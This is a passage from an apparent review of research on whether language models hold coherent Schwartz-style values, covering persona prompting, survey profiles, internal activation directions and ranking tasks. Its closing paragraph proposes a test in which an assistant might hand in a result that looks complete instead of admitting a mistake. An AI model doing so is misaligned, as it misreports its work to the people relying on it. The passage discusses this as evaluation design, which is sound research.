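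The score for the mixture can't replace that test. Suppose that a share w of the respondents have value prompts and that the rest all give one identical, unprompted set of scores. The covariance of values i and j in the whole population is then

w·cᵢⱼ + w(1 − w)·dᵢdⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is their covariance among the prompted respondents and dᵢ is the difference between the two groups' average scores for value i. If the groups have the same averages, the second term disappears. Every covariance and variance shrinks by the same factor, and the correlations don't change at all. An unprompted model that never varied could make up half the population and leave the circle intact. The small gain from 0.81 to 0.83 therefore doesn't show that the unprompted answers have any structure of their own.

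Yehudai and colleagues used five further tests to study behaviour. The personas rated how likely they were to donate to nine kinds of cause, how often they helped others and how often they did 85 everyday things. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played a game in which they could keep 15 shekels or give them to a partner. If they gave the money away, a charity would receive another 15 shekels. For each test, the researchers correlated the ten values with the behaviours and compared the resulting table with one from human studies. A score of 1 would mean that the two tables had the same pattern.

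The average over the five tests ranged from 0.458 for Llama 3 8B to 0.680 for Qwen3-235B. The charity game matched best, at 0.78 on average, though its human data come from only 46 students. Self-reported helping matched worst, at 0.39, with no match for Llama 3 8B (−0.04).

These figures are respectable for simulated survey research but weaker as evidence about behaviour, because nearly all of the "behaviour" is a persona describing itself, and the game involved no real money. The prompts also contain some of the answers. The benevolence prompt mentions being helpful, honest and loyal, so a persona that reports helping people may only be repeating its description. In a related test with yes-or-no statements, prompts that gave only a value's name produced the expected oppositions less consistently.

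Yehudai and colleagues also replaced the value prompt with a questionnaire that a value-prompted model had already filled in. The average match with human behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better this way, but several models did much worse, so they could act out a described value but not infer it from someone's answers. The researchers "do not make any claims about internal psychological states" of the models. Their results support using value prompts to simulate people, at least for questionnaires, but provide little evidence about an assistant with no persona.

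Lakerveld's bachelor's thesis, *Exploring the value-action gap* (2026), compared values and actions more directly. For each dilemma, several recent open models rated their agreement with a value and separately chose one of six actions, three supporting the value and three opposing it. Without a persona, the models most often agreed strongly with the value but chose an action that supported it only mildly. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which treats "strongly agree" as equivalent to the most forceful action.

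Personas with consistent cultural attitudes mostly narrowed the gap. Personas with conflicting attitudes, such as a religious person who supports abortion rights, gave mixed results. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap grew from 0.56 to 0.65 on a scale that goes up to 2. Many real people hold such combinations of beliefs, so good results for personas with one dominant value may not carry over to them.

### Answers without an assigned value

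In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 106 models on 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, work and family. The survey's latest wave had about 95,000 respondents around the world. The researchers put every question to each model in 625 invented situations, which varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. The answers therefore don't purely reflect the models' defaults, but the situations only described circumstances and did not assign the models one of Schwartz's values.

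The models formed a narrow cluster at the edge of the human range. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than any national group in the survey. Most were also further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Almost all of that distance came from differences in averages rather than in the amount of variation.

Rozen and colleagues suggested that unprompted answers come from quirks of the training data, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an "intrinsic value system". Their findings conflict less than their conclusions, because answers that keep to one profile will form a narrow cluster and also lack the variation needed for a value map. The cluster is good evidence that the profile is stable, but not that it is coherent.

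The comparison with countries also exaggerates how unusual the model's narrow variation is, because a country's variation comes from thousands of people and the model's comes from one system in different situations. One person followed through 625 situations would probably vary less than a nation too. A fairer benchmark would be the variation within individuals, which psychologists have measured by asking people about their values from one moment to the next.

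A more serious problem is how Zhang and colleagues turned survey answers into values. The World Values Survey doesn't measure Schwartz's ten values in this form, so they had five language models decide by majority vote which values each question reflected. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which belong to opposing groups on the circle. Anyone who cares about friends then gets a higher score for both, and the data can't show a trade-off between them. The five models also included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and others that the study tested.

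The human results are a further reason for doubt, because this scoring ranks power second for the average person in the world, whereas people who fill in Schwartz's questionnaire rank it last. If the ten scores are mislabeled, the finding that models vary little is mostly unaffected, but claims about which values they hold may be wrong, so I would not compare these profiles with rankings from the PVQ-RR.

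The situations changed the answers. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most, while universalism and benevolence hardly moved. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering slightly raised its scores for hedonism and achievement, and made it less sensitive to most kinds of situation but more sensitive to risk. Profiles also differed between successive releases of the same model family. A value profile therefore means little unless it comes with the exact model version, the wording of the prompt and whether the model reasoned first.

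### Directions inside the model

Questionnaires record only what a model writes. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied models' internal activity, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They worked mainly with two small Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers took 26,334 real user queries and had the models answer them twice, once with no value instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise one of the ten values. GPT-4o-mini then judged which answers expressed the value. For each value, Han and colleagues computed

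direction = average activity in answers that express the value − average activity in answers that don't.

This gave them an unprompted and a prompted direction for every value. Adding either one to a model's activity as it answered the questionnaire raised the score for that value. For Qwen2.5-7B in English, the average increase on the six-point scale was 1.86 points with the unprompted directions and 2.44 with the prompted ones.

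The prompted and unprompted directions overlapped, so Han and colleagues separated their shared part from their differences. The shared parts for the ten values formed a pattern that resembled Schwartz's circle more closely than random arrangements did. The differences did not form such a circle.

This is some of the best evidence that models represent the relations between values, because it doesn't depend on 19 assigned personas. But the models could be representing what the values mean more than how they prioritise them. A direction that separates caring from uncaring text helps a model recognise and write caring text, whatever its own priorities are. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have contributed to the pattern. If it often credited the same answer with both benevolence and universalism, that alone would make their directions similar.

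The part specific to prompting was similar for all ten values, which suggests that it has little to do with any one of them. When Han and colleagues strengthened it, the models also followed instructions better in tasks unrelated to values, such as using the requested grammatical gender in a translation. The unprompted part was associated with more varied wording. Even the full unprompted direction for achievement, which includes the common part, led to answers that often used words such as "work" and "project", while the full prompted direction led to answers that repeatedly used "achievement" and "goals".

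A score obtained with a value anchor therefore probably reflects both a model's knowledge of what the value involves and its ability to follow the prompt. If one model produces a better circle than another, it may just be better at following instructions. Researchers could check this by testing both models on role instructions unrelated to values.

### Other instruments

On a rating scale, a model can avoid trade-offs by giving everything a high score, as GPT-4 nearly did for six values when it answered under different names. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) prevented this by making respondents sort 140 moral statements into nine columns of fixed size, with room for only eight statements in the top column. Thirty-five people sorted the statements, and 12 models did so ten times at each of two temperatures.

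The models' maps of the statements resembled the human map only weakly. The correlation after Procrustes fitting was at most 0.37, and for two Gemini models it was below 0.1. But the human map came from differences between people, who fell into three groups with distinct moral outlooks, while each model's map came from small differences between repetitions of one prompt. This is the same low-variance problem, so one would expect a weak match even from a model with sensible priorities.

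Two Qwen3 models put the statements in the same order every time, even at temperature 0.7, so Zheng and colleagues could not compute a map for them. The models may have had firm priorities, or they may have listed the statements in the order they received them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost as repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.997 between runs at temperature 0, but its map had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human map. GPT-5.1's map matched the human map most closely at that temperature, but its answers were the least repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.47 between runs.

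Rewording the instructions changed GPT-5.1's rankings substantially. Its average rankings under different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. The check used only three runs per wording, but it suggests that a single prompt may not be a reliable way to measure a model's priorities.

Earlier work had found models less sensitive to wording. In 2024, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* compared models with 165 people and found that large models were at least as consistent across rewordings and related questions. Chat models, like people, were less consistent about controversial topics such as euthanasia than about women's rights. The newer test may have found more instability because ranking 140 statements is much harder than answering a yes-or-no question about one topic.

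Schwartz's categories may also be the wrong ones for language models. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to derive categories from models' own writing. They collected 123 value words from model-generated text, asked models for advice on questions related to each, and had another model score the values in the replies. A statistical analysis of which values rose and fell together produced five groups: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Risk-taking was opposed to social responsibility, rule-following and rationality, and the five groups formed a circle.

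However, the 693 "subjects" in this study were 33 models, each run with 21 prompts. One prompt was a standard assistant instruction, and the other 20 came from the value anchors of Rozen and colleagues, with "AI assistant" in place of "person". Much of the variation therefore came from Schwartz's theory, and those prompts would tend to produce an opposition between adventure and rules. The same variation helps explain why Cronbach's alpha was between 0.72 and 0.96 here, when it had been close to zero for unprompted models.

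Ye and colleagues report that their five groups fit the data better than Schwartz's values. On one standard index, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90, their five groups scored 0.68, Schwartz's four groups scored 0.56, and his ten values scored 0.23. Schwartz's values did slightly better on another index. None of the three systems fits well, so it is still unclear whether Schwartz's categories should be replaced.

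### Four separate measurements

Together, these studies suggest separately measuring four things that tend to be grouped under the word "consistent", since a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The average profile is the model's typical score for each value when no one tells it whom to imitate. Measuring it takes many runs and several wordings of the instructions, and the results need to include how much the scores change across runs and wordings.

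Agreement among items shows whether the questions for one value get similar answers within a single run. If a, b and c are the answers to the three tradition items, a simple measure is

gap = (|a − b| + |b − c| + |a − c|) / 3.

Answers of 5, 5 and 4 have a gap of 0.67, and answers of 6, 4 and 2 have a gap of 2.67. A small gap is not enough to show that a model treats the items as one value, because a model that answers 5 to everything has no gaps. Researchers should therefore also compute the gap for sets of three items that measure different values. If the gaps between items for the same value are no smaller than the gaps in these mixed sets, the model is not treating those items as one value. Researchers can then use human questionnaire answers to judge how much disagreement is normal.

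The value-anchor experiment measured structure across personas. The result depends on which personas the researchers choose and in what proportions, so they should report both, along with the score of a human sample of the same size. Personas with mixed or conflicting priorities would make the test harder and more realistic.

Claims about behaviour need evidence from outside the questionnaire. Researchers can test a simulated person by comparing the persona's choices with those of real people who have similar values. To test the model itself, they can give it tasks in which values conflict, without naming the values, and record what it does. For example, an assistant that rates honesty highly might have to choose between admitting a mistake in its work and handing in a result that looks complete. If the model's average profile doesn't predict such choices, the profile describes little more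 than how the model fills in questionnaires.
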